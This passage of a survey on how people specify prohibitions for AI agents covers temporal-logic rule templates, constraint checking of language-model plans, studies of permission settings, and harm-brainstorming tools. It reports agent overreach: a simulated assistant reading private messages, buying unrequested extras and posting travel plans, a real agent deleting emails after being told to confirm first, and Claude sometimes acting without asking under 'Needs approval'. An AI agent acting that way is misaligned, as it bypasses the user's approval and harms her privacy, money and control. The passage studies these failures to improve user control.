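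It can also protect her better than a rule she writes about a tool. Suppose she forbids the agent to mention the appointment in any email. The agent could obey and still write "moved because of a clinic appointment" in the meeting's description, where Bob can read it. Both requirements in the example concern notifications, and the privacy specification checks only email, so none of them would prevent this. An analyst who starts from the loss would look at every route by which information can reach Bob, including the calendar itself. The user knows that Bob mustn't find out, but only the agent or someone who knows the system can tell her that he can see the description.

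## Turning a wish into a rule a machine can check

"Bob must not find out about my appointment" is clear to a person, but no program can observe what Bob finds out. A rule that software can check has to refer to something observable, such as whether an email has been sent. Two research systems help non-experts write such rules: AutoTap for smart homes, and U-Define for plans that a language model generates. Participants mostly knew what they wanted before they began, so the experiments measure how well people express a prohibition, not whether they think of it.

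### An open window in the rain

Many smart-home apps let people write rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Someone who never wants the window open in the rain might write "If it begins to rain, close the window". *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how a sensible rule can fall short. The rule acts only when the rain begins, so if a person or another rule opens the window ten minutes later, nothing closes it.

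The rule responds to an event at a single moment, but the wish is about two states that last. AutoTap lets people state directly that "it is raining" and "the window is open" should never be true together. It then works out which rules the home needs.

A home with one window has four possible situations, because it is either raining or dry and the window is either open or closed. Only one of the four is forbidden, and the home can enter it in two ways. AutoTap finds both and adds a rule for each:

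- If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window.
- If the window opens while it is raining, close the window.

Each AutoTap rule has to act on something the home controls, such as the window, rather than the rain. It also has to allow harmless behaviour. A rule that kept the window shut all year would satisfy the wish, but it would also stop people from opening the window on dry days.

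Under the second rule, the window opens briefly in the rain before it closes. This hardly matters for a window, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to Bob. Zhang and colleagues mention "disabling rules", which would block an action under certain conditions instead of reacting to it, as a possible improvement. An agent would need such rules for any action it can't undo.

### What people asked of their homes

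The researchers first surveyed 71 users of smart devices through MTurk to find out what kinds of rules people want. About a quarter had a degree or job in computing or technology. Each participant imagined a house with 27 smart devices and wrote ten statements that should hold at all times, with only occasional exceptions, if any. The researchers asked for, if possible, five things that should always be true and five that should never be true.

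Seven templates covered about 99% of the statements. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw four examples before they started, such as a bedroom that should never be colder than 65 degrees, and these examples changed what they wrote.

| Template | A participant's wish | Share without examples | Share with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state always or never holds | The fridge is always on | 40.6% | 14.7% |
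| An event never happens | The thermostat never goes above 75 degrees | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| A state lasts at least or at most a certain time | The lights stay on for at least 30 seconds | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Several states always or never occur together | The washing machine and dishwasher never run at once | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A state depends on another state | The stove is off if nobody is home | 1.6% | 7.5% |
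| An event depends on a state | The window never opens while the air conditioning is on | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event depends on another event | The door locks after I come in | 5.3% | 13.8% |

Simple statements about one state fell from 40.6% to 14.7%. The last three templates all contain a condition, and together they rose from 33.2% to 62.0%.

Examples might help people avoid writing rules that are too strict. Someone about to tell an agent "never buy anything" might see the example "never buy anything over $20 without asking me" and realize she can add a condition.

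Sample objectives did not help business students write fuller lists. This doesn't contradict the smart-home survey, where everyone had to write ten statements and nobody checked what they had left out, so it shows only that examples changed the form of the rules. An agent could probably get the benefit of examples without the harm by waiting until the user has written her own list before showing examples that include conditions, though nobody has tested this with rules for agents.

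### Two templates in temporal logic

AutoTap turns each completed template into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about a sequence of steps. Besides the usual signs for "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), two of its operators are enough to write most prohibitions:

- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- X p means that p is true at the next step.

The template "[event] should never happen" becomes ¬F(event). For an agent that must never place an order, the rule is ¬F(order), which means the agent does not place an order now or at any later step.

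The template "[event] should never happen when [state]" becomes ¬F(state ∧ X event), where X means that the event happens in the step right after the state holds. For example, "Never place an order when I have not seen the total" becomes ¬F(¬seen ∧ X order). An agent that searches for eggs, fills a basket and then places the order breaks this rule, because the user still hasn't seen the total just before the order. If the agent shows her the total before ordering, it keeps the rule.

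The formula gives the right answer only if the facts supplied to it are correct. If the agent shows a total of $12 and then switches to a shop where the eggs cost $31, "seen" has to become false again, or the rule will permit the order. Someone has to build that reset into the software, because the formula doesn't include it.

Both templates produce safety properties. Any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Formally, φ is a safety property if every infinite sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that violates φ has some step sₙ such that every sequence beginning with s₀, …, sₙ also violates φ. A monitor, which is a program that checks steps as they happen, can therefore detect every violation from the steps so far. If it receives each action before the action takes effect, it can also prevent the violation.

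A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent replies to Bob". However long Bob has waited, the agent might still reply tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "the agent replies to Bob within a day", turns the rule into a safety property.

All seven of AutoTap's templates produce safety properties. The two forms most useful for an agent, "never do this" and "never do this before that", also do so, provided that software can observe both "this" and "that".

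### Fourteen tasks and one misleading word

In a second study, Zhang and colleagues compared AutoTap's templates with ordinary if-then rules. They randomly assigned 78 people from MTurk to one of the two interfaces. After a short tutorial, each person tried to express seven of 14 wishes. The descriptions of the wishes avoided wording that would give away the right template.

In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on the drawstring of the open curtains. People using the templates could prevent this with one statement saying that the vacuum should never be on while the curtains are open. People writing if-then rules needed two, one for when the vacuum starts and one for when the curtains open. More than 95% of them failed to write both, while fewer than 45% of the template users got the task wrong.

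People using the templates gave a higher share of correct answers on all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Those five generally needed several if-then rules. When one rule was enough, as in keeping a room from getting too hot, the two groups often did about equally well. One task needed either two template statements or six rules, and nobody in either group covered every case. In another, the vacuum had to wait until guests had left, and most people forgot to make it start again.

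Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they based the tasks on wishes from their first study, so the set probably favours templates. Participants made fewer mistakes with the templates but rated them slightly lower for usability, at 63.2 compared with 70.4 for the rules, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

Many of those who got the vacuum task wrong with templates specified that "the curtain is open" and "the vacuum is on" should *always* occur together. Taken literally, this means each must be true whenever the other is, so opening the curtains would start the vacuum.

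McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, a study of 174 smart-home users, 84% of whom had no experience in computing. They gave each person a goal and a template to complete, with a choice between "always" and "never". The results below are for the goal of keeping the windows closed when it rains.

| Template | Correct overall | Correct with "always" | Correct with "never" |
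|---|---|---|---|
| I [always/never] want __ | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| __ should [always/never] be active | 91% | 97% | 71% |
| __ should [always/never] be active while __ | 67% | 64% | 86% |
| __ and __ should [always/never] occur together | 37% | 0% | 89% |

McCall and colleagues think people read "always occur together" as "if one, then the other", whereas in the software it means "each only with the other". Accuracy depended on the goal as well as the template. Across all templates, 74% of answers were correct for the windows, 51% for a dryer that mustn't run before five o'clock, and 28% for a room that must stay cool at night. Experience with computing or home automation made no consistent difference.

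An agent's maker therefore can't assume that a template is clear because it looks like English. The agent could reduce the risk by describing a consequence of the rule before saving it: "If you open the curtains, I will start the vacuum. Is that what you want?" A person who has misread "together" would probably notice the mistake.

### Plain language, marked hard or soft

Templates also restrict what people can ask for. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people write constraints in their own words and mark each one hard or soft. A parent planning a week in Venice might mark "the children must wear flotation devices in the water" as hard and "keep a relaxed pace" as soft.

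*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, which used templates and a slider for how strictly to apply each rule. A lower setting made the software less likely to check the rule at all. Users found it hard to choose a number or predict its effect, so U-Define replaced the slider with the two labels.

The label determines how the software checks the constraint. A hard constraint goes through four steps:

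1. A language model translates it into LTL and then into the format of a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach and looks for broken rules.
2. The software translates the result back into plain language. The user accepts it, or deletes it and tries again.
3. A language model drafts three plans for the user's request and translates each into the model checker's format.
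4. The model checker goes through each plan and lists the hard constraints it breaks.

For soft constraints, another language model reads the plan, awards it one to five stars and explains the rating.

The model checker is exact, but it only compares a translated rule with a translated plan. If either translation is wrong, a plan that breaks the user's actual rule can pass the check. U-Define also shows plans that break hard constraints, listing those with the fewest violations first. It tells the user about the violations and leaves them to decide what to do, so a "hard" constraint doesn't make the system reject a plan that breaks it. The system also doesn't check whether an agent then follows the plan.

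Users depend on the translation back into words because they can't be expected to read the formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students who had taken lectures on LTL and researchers who already knew it. Both groups made mistakes, most often when turning English into LTL. The project began after two members of the team heard a talk that introduced LTL with an error that neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, had noticed.

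### What the 83% measured

Lee and colleagues tested the translation by comparing the software's formulas with their own for 36 hard constraints that participants in their first study had written. The average score was 83.12% for these constraints and 97.4% for three plans with 55 steps in total.

The researchers label these figures accuracy, but the figures measure how similar two pieces of text are, based on the number of characters one would have to change to turn one into the other. Text similarity can be a poor guide to meaning. The formulas G(¬order) and G(order), where G means "at every step", are 89% similar because they differ by one character out of nine, but the first forbids ordering and the second requires the agent to order at every step.

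In 13 translations, the software used the wrong label, such as "mom_external_battery_charger" instead of "mom_takes_battery_charger". A person would guess that these mean the same thing, but a model checker treats them as unrelated facts and could give the wrong result for the rule. Correcting these labels would raise the score to 94.32%. Four other translations left out part of a condition. For example, one participant wanted the cook to get a snack during the cooking, but the formula only required a snack at some point, so one after dinner would have satisfied it. The software made no mistakes with operators such as F.

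U-Define used GPT-4 and a version of LLaMA 7B trained for this translation, both far behind current models. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from software specifications. They judged the formulas by meaning and concluded that general-purpose models can now translate requirements well enough to be useful in practice, without special training. Even newer models have since appeared, so translation is probably becoming a smaller part of the problem.

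Newcomb and Ochoa also had each model explain which words in the requirement produced each part of its formula. This could help a user notice that "during the cooking" was missing from the formula.

### Twelve everyday users

In U-Define's first user study, 12 people recruited through university mailing lists planned a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried four versions of the system: one with both hard and soft constraints, one with only soft constraints, one with only hard constraints, and one with neither. The table compares the full system with the other three.

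| Full system compared with | Participants' ratings | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | Better performance (p = .0037), more useful (p = .0003), more satisfying (p = .0052) | Fewer (p < .0001) |
| Soft only | No significant difference | Fewer (p = .0176) |
| Hard only | More useful (p = .0074), more satisfying (p = .0413) | More (p = .0008) |

"Performance" here means the participants' own opinion of the output. Nobody independently scored the plans, so the study shows that people liked having both kinds of constraint, but not that their holiday plans were better.

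People made few changes when they had only hard constraints, but each check took about three minutes and several participants felt less inclined to explore. With only soft constraints, they experimented freely but had to look for violations themselves. One participant wondered how a plan that broke hard rules could still get five stars.

Participants said hard constraints relieved them of checking the plan themselves, which makes the software's checking mistakes more serious. Six of the 12 were frustrated when the software misread a rule or missed a violation, and one called a single missed rule a "deal breaker". Lee and colleagues recommend using hard constraints sparingly. For an agent, this is good advice only if the user still states everything she couldn't accept, because a prohibition against a serious loss shouldn't become a preference just to keep the list short.

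Five participants first wrote a constraint as soft, then made it hard when they saw a plan that neglected it and realized how much it mattered to them. An agent could therefore show users a draft plan before asking which rules are absolute.

### Rules on autopilot

In the second study, six professionals used U-Define on planning tasks from their own work. They had between three and 32 years of experience and included a construction superintendent, an accountant and a manager of graduate programmes. They found hard constraints quicker to write than soft ones, which they often left blank. Many of the hard constraints came from regulations, budgets and deadlines. A family has fewer such sources, so it may not find hard constraints as easy to write.

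LTL suited some of the experts' rules but not others. "No work may begin before permits are approved" concerns the order of events, which LTL expresses well. "Stay within a $3500 budget" requires addition, "at least one faculty speaker" requires counting, and "permits take one month to be approved" requires a measure of time. The software could not fully verify rules like these. Verification failed more often for the experts than for the everyday users, and the experts rated the system's performance lower.

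The budget is the most worrying of these for an agent that shops, since a spending limit is one of the first rules a user is likely to want. A fairly simple solution is to have ordinary code add up the costs and report whether the total is over the limit, which makes ¬F(over_budget) a normal safety property. For rules that the software can check only in part, Lee and colleagues recommend showing users which part it has verified and which part rests on a less reliable check.

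All six experts had trouble collecting and entering their constraints. They had done the work so often that they followed many of the rules on "autopilot" and couldn't recall them all. Some rules also depended on knowledge the software lacked. For example, it interpreted "one year" as twelve months when the expert meant a nine-month academic year. The experts suggested templates for common rules, a memory of earlier projects and imports from spreadsheets. These could recover rules that someone had already recorded, but not rules that nobody had ever needed to write down.

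Neither system was designed to find missing constraints, and none of the studies measured how many were missing. AutoTap's second study gave participants the wishes to express. The U-Define scenarios came with sample constraints, such as flotation devices for the children and diabetes medication after meals, and nobody compared the participants' lists with a fuller one. Five experts said the plans contained useful ideas they hadn't considered, but these were ideas for the plan, and the study doesn't report whether any of these ideas led to a new rule.

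Checking may make an omission harder to notice. AutoTap deliberately permits everything that no property forbids, and U-Define reports no violations when a plan obeys every rule. A plan for Venice could pass every check and still put Susan, a child who gets seasick, on a boat for three hours because nobody had mentioned her seasickness. If it comes up in a premortem, her parent can fill in AutoTap's template fairly easily: "Booking a boat trip should never happen when it lasts more than 20 minutes and Susan is coming."

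## Standing permission rules tried by 113 people

Many agents offer much broader settings than a rule about Susan's boat trips, which covers one child and one kind of booking. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. One of them, Anthropic's Claude chatbot, lets users mark each permission "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Yan tested standing rules like these in August 2026. People who set rules let more overreach through than people who approved each action separately, although such rules look like an easy way for a non-expert to state prohibitions. Most of the people who set rules had chosen "ask" and then said yes when the agent asked.

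### An assistant's day

Yan recruited US residents through the website UserTesting and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 people in the final sample received $10 each and took about 11 minutes. They supervised a simulated assistant through a morning of email, an afternoon trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 pass to the airport lounge.

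Everyone first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. There were two questions for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Participants then worked under one of three designs:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action themselves.
- 44 people had help from an automated review. A language model had decided beforehand which actions fitted the task. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
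- 35 people set a rule for each of the four categories: "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the journey time, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

Yan calls these rules user-authored, which slightly overstates the participants' role. They made four choices, each from three options, and wrote nothing in their own words.

### What got through

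| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the people with automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead under all three designs.

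Rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving over approving everything was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow with use, because people set the rules only once.

The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "automatically" rules let 15 run. Their "ask" rules prompted them about the other 199, and they approved 133. The assistant therefore carried out 148 overreach actions, most of which the rule-writers had personally approved.

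Participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved, even when the task didn't call for them. A traveller may be pleased to be offered $12 insurance, for example. The eight opening questions allow a stricter test of whether an approved action was unwanted. Of the 199 prompts, 56 concerned the sort of thing the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of those anyway. The other 109 approvals didn't contradict anything they had said. The experiment therefore shows that rule-writers allowed more than they had asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that they allowed things they didn't want.

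### Why most people chose "ask"

The table shows which rules people set. In the first three rows, the split between "never" and "automatically" is inferred from Yan's counts of blocked and automatic actions.

| Category | Ask | Never | Automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Sending or publishing | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleting | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| Private information | 23 | 10 | 2 |
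| All rules | 114 | 16 | 10 |

One explanation is that the categories were too broad. Spending, sending and deleting each included both overreach and required actions. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. The six "never" rules in these three categories blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones, so it was reasonable to avoid them.

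This doesn't explain the private-information rules. Both actions in that category, reading the user's bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required action. Participants couldn't know that when they chose, but both opening questions about the category described the assistant looking at something the user hadn't asked it to open. Even so, 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never" for this category alone, they would have blocked 54.3% of overreach, fairly close to the 59.6% for people who were asked to approve every action.

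People also hesitated to set firm rules when their own answers had been firm. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "never" to both questions about a category, or "automatically" to both, but only 11 of these pairs became the matching rule. Ten became "ask". Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. A person may not want an assistant to read her messages but still be unwilling to rule it out for every future case. If she chooses "ask", she keeps her options open but has not yet forbidden anything.

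People might find it easier to commit to narrower rules. "Never buy an extra I didn't ask for" would have blocked the insurance and the lounge pass and allowed the ride. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", they should see examples of the actions they would be prompted about. That could help them much as draft plans helped some U-Define users realise which of their constraints were hard. Neither idea has been tested yet.

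### Why they said yes

The rule-writers approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than the other two groups did. Someone may have chosen "ask" for spending because the categories were broad, but that can't explain why she then approved the lounge pass, because the prompt named the pass and its price.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
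| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All prompts for overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

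Differences in who saw the prompts could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Strict people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so more lenient people answered them. But among all overreach actions, whether or not they led to a prompt, 60% went ahead for the rule-writers and 40% for the people who had to approve each action. Without the 15 actions that ran automatically, the rule-writers' figure is still 54%.

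Fatigue doesn't fit the results either. The people asked to approve each action had the most prompts and approved overreach least often. People with automated review had about as many prompts as the rule-writers but approved far fewer of the overreach actions. The rule-writers also didn't rush, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for the people asked to approve each action.

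Another possibility is that setting a rule makes later approval feel safe. *Misplaced Confidences*, an earlier privacy study by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, tested whether people disclose more when they feel more in control of their information. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2012), people with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information, and with larger audiences. A person who has just told an assistant to ask first may likewise feel that she has dealt with the danger.

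Yan's data don't directly support this. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and the ratings didn't differ reliably. The idea could still be right, because a single question at the end could easily miss a feeling that affected decisions along the way. Another possible explanation is that people who choose "ask" mean "that's fine, as long as you check with me", so the prompt meets their only condition. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the designs differed in several ways at once. A better test would give everyone the same "ask" rules but let only half the participants choose the rules themselves. If choosing matters, that half should approve more.

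People's decisions also depend on what the prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken a restriction set by the user. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent is about to send a file it built from the raw invoices. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details, the original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. When the same facts were rearranged to spell out the consequence, people approved 24.2%, although the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance.

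The better prompts, which spelled out the consequence, raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. The restrictions came from the researchers. Yan's prompts described each action but didn't indicate whether the task called for it. An agent could also repeat the user's own words when it asks for permission: "You told me never to read your private messages. Do you want me to read them now?" This might have stopped some of the 24 approvals that contradicted an earlier "never".

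### No stakes and no preparation

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the group that set rules, because it was the smallest. In the original random sample of 94 people, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the people who approved everything, so the later recruits did not cause the result. But only 16 of the 94 were rule-writers, which is surprisingly few if each design had an equal chance, possibly because more people gave up at the extra step. If so, those who stayed may have been unusually compliant.

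The assistant followed a script, and participants couldn't lose money or embarrass themselves in front of a real colleague. People may be more careful with their own bank account, or less careful when no researcher is recording their choices. The simulated assistant also always obeyed its rules, unlike the real agent in Yan's opening example, which deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it to confirm first. A real product can also ask for approval less often than its label suggests. Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes went ahead without asking under "Needs approval", for example when it created a draft email.

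The most important limit for this subject is that participants set the rules without first using an elicitation method. They answered eight short questions, then spent roughly half a minute on all four rules. They didn't imagine a careless relative, explain a failed trip or name a loss they couldn't accept. The poor result is therefore evidence against offering people broad categories and three buttons, but not against misuse cases, premortems or hazard analysis, which might have given participants a reason to choose "never" or helped them write a narrower rule.

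### Labelling the tools

A rule against deleting things works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the main experiment, Yan had assigned every action to a category by hand. A separate test checked whether a language model could assign the categories from a tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Three people had labelled 120 tools for comparison, and 20 of these were used to refine the model's instructions.

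On the other 100 tools, the model chose all the right action labels for 69% and the main one for 90%. Many of these tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, so it would probably do better on a typical set. Keyword matching found the main action for 78.3% of all 120 tools, against 90.0% for the model.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to the next. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to protect users on their own.

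Even with perfect labels, the software couldn't apply the narrower rule that a user would probably prefer, because the model labels what a tool can do in general, not the particular request. A payment tool gets the same label whether it is about to pay for the ride or the lounge pass.

### Whose data, and for what

People also avoided commitment in an earlier and larger study. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants imagined training a personal assistant in the year 2049. The researchers recruited 205 US adults through Prolific and kept the answers of 203. They didn't select for people outside the software industry. For each of 20 requests, such as planning a weekend away, each participant decided which personal data the assistant could share with which app.

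Participants could choose from four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. On average, they chose "always" for 33.8% of the data and "never" for 10.7%, and asked to be consulted again about the rest, which was more than half. Yan's participants set a similar share of rules, 11%, to "never", though the two studies asked about different things.

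The answers depended heavily on context. People refused permanently in 16.9% of cases involving finance but only 2.9% involving entertainment. Even within travel, they chose "always" 43.9% of the time for the calendar but 17.8% for online file storage, where the assistant would look for documents such as passport scans. A single rule for "travel data" would treat the two sources the same, just as a rule for "spending" would treat the ride and the lounge pass the same.

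Participants' choices also depended on the person. Participants largely agreed about sharing their music history but were deeply divided over account passwords and details of their employment. In finance, shopping and travel, between 32% and 44% of people either allowed everything or refused everything, while the rest decided item by item.

Wu and colleagues included unnecessary data in a quarter of the requests. Participants refused to share this data 62.5% of the time when they recognised that the assistant didn't need it, but shared it about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it did. So people often have to realise that a task can be done without something before they can forbid it. An agent could help by explaining what would change if they refused: "I can book the hotel without your passport number, but you will have to show your passport at the desk."

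### Predicting the answer

If people won't commit to rules, software might predict their decisions instead. Wu and colleagues built a predictor that used a person's earlier answers, some facts about them and the answers of similar participants. It was right 85.1% of the time. But they tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, which excludes most decisions, because people usually wanted the assistant to ask again.

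About 69% of the answers in the test were "always share", so a program that shared everything would have scored about 69%. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the predictor scored slightly worse, at 66.9%. Answers from one to four earlier requests raised the score to 77.7%. The full version would still have made the serious mistake of sharing the data in 15.2% of the cases where a person had said "never share".

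Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested whether language models could predict people's answers without any earlier answers to work from. They gave nine models descriptions of 1,000 real people from five studies, including 200 of Wu and colleagues' participants. The descriptions covered people's experience with AI, attitudes to privacy and, where available, age and education. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of people's actual answers. On the data-access questions it matched 42.7%, while guessing the most common answer to each question would have matched 54.0%. This comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because working out the most common answers requires data it wasn't given.

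People's statements about privacy were often a poor guide to what they would share. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference, so newer models may not do much better without better information about the person. Flemings and Annavaram suggest adding people's reasons for their decisions.

A few of the user's own decisions therefore seem more useful than a profile of her, but the decisions she makes at a permission prompt may be the wrong ones to learn from. Yan's assistant asked 23 rule-writers for permission to read private messages, and 17 said yes. A predictor trained on those approvals would learn to open the messages without asking, even for a user who had said at the start that it never should.

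## Software that suggests possible failures

Software can list what might go wrong and let the user decide what to forbid, rather than predict what she will allow. The list could show people dangers they would have missed, but they could also accept it and stop thinking for themselves. Researchers have tested such lists mostly on people who build or study AI products, and no participant in the studies below was delegating a task to an agent.

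### A list of harms beside the prompt

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who make AI applications by writing instructions for a language model. The tool compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and shows an alert if it finds similar ones. A sidebar lists these reports, along with possible uses and harms that a language model suggests. A larger view shows the model's suggestions as a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. Users can add, edit or delete any branch. The earlier AHA! (2023) also used language models to write examples of how an AI system could harm particular groups.

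The researchers tested Farsight in 42 individual sessions with Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then did the same for software that detects toxic comments, this time with help. A third used Farsight, a third used a shorter version without the tree, and a third used a written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser without help.

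People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first, and those who had used the shorter version listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The software therefore doesn't seem to have replaced people's own thinking, at least in the short term. But people did the last task straight after using the software, and it closely resembled the first. The researchers also tested each group's change separately, without comparing the changes between groups.

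At first, most people began with ways the software could fail, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more began with who might use it and for what, much as a misuse case starts with a character. Those who had used the tree were especially likely to consider people affected indirectly. One participant using the tree saw separate suggestions about online moderators and hate groups, and added that hate groups might send the moderators death threats.

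It is harder to tell whether the extra harms were worth having. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom also wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms from all the sessions. Each harm was scored for likelihood and severity by three of them, who did not know which tool its author had used. Average scores did not differ significantly between the tools, but the raters barely agreed, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three raters gave 1, 4 and 3 out of 4 for the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

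Some of the suggestions were too general. For a maths tutor, Farsight showed articles about chatbots making things up, which two participants found irrelevant. It also suggested that scammers might use the tutor to explain investment schemes, which some found useful and others far-fetched. Wang and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore alerts because most don't lead to any action. One participant felt anxious about misuse that they could do little to prevent. An agent's user can do more, because if the agent's own action would cause a harm, she can write a rule against that action.

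### Help for a team that is stuck

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compares teams with and without AI help. All 54 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each team included at least two people with a computing background. Six teams listed benefits, risks and remedies for a chatbot companion, and four did so for software that helps monitor patients and allocate kidney transplants. Half of the teams assigned to each system could use the AI.

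| Ideas listed | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: remedies | 78 | 54 |
| Kidney software: benefits | 33 | 27 |
| Kidney software: risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney software: remedies | 59 | 29 |

Teams with AI listed 48% more ideas for the chatbot and 41% more for the kidney software than teams without it. (The paper gives the second figure as 22%, which matches the increase in benefits alone.) They listed only 20% and 10% more risks, the category closest to prohibitions. Each side had three teams for the chatbot and two for the kidney software, so one talkative team could account for differences of that size.

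Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering scored every idea. For the chatbot, the AI-assisted teams' risks scored slightly higher for plausibility and severity, but not for novelty. The raters also judged how specific each risk was to the product, which is a reasonable test of whether AI makes lists more generic. AI assistance made no difference to specificity for the chatbot, but for the kidney software the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific, at 1.96 out of 3 compared with 1.75.

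An early version of the tool contributed ideas every five to seven minutes, and people in the trial workshops found it intrusive, so the final version responded only when asked and gave hints at first rather than complete ideas. Teams used it mostly when they ran out of ideas or time. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI wait until people are stuck. The advice is sensible, but they based it on watching the teams and asking what they preferred, and didn't test timing as a separate condition.

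The chatbot teams with AI also finished less anxious about being responsible for the product and more comfortable recommending it to a friend, even though they had listed more risks. Premortems have usually lowered confidence in a plan. The difference may be because these teams also listed more than twice as many benefits, or because they had more remedies.

### Anchoring on the machine's suggestions

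People anchor on a suggestion when their own ideas stay close to it. In the brainstorming study, the AI wrote fewer than a quarter of the ideas, which is some evidence that it did not take over. If that share refers to the teams with the tool, those teams wrote more than 285 ideas themselves, compared with 261 from the teams without it.

But a list can grow longer while covering a narrower range of subjects. One participant worried that the AI had influenced the team, which might have come up with different ideas without it. Another noticed that people became less critical of its suggestions when they were short of time. These are only remarks, and neither this study nor the one on Farsight measured how closely people's own ideas followed the AI's. The closest experimental evidence is still the study of business students, who left out more objectives after seeing samples.

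Someone using an agent is probably more vulnerable to anchoring than these teams were, because she has no colleagues to raise a different subject and is likely to be in a hurry. Several teams preferred to develop their own ideas before asking the AI, as Bond and colleagues also recommended.

### Learning from past incidents

An agent could avoid far-fetched suggestions by mentioning only things that have already gone wrong. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, do this for new AI products. Their software searches 2,034 past incidents and ranks them by how relevant they are to the product. It compares eight attributes, such as the technology and the field of use, as well as the written descriptions. The score is:

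score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

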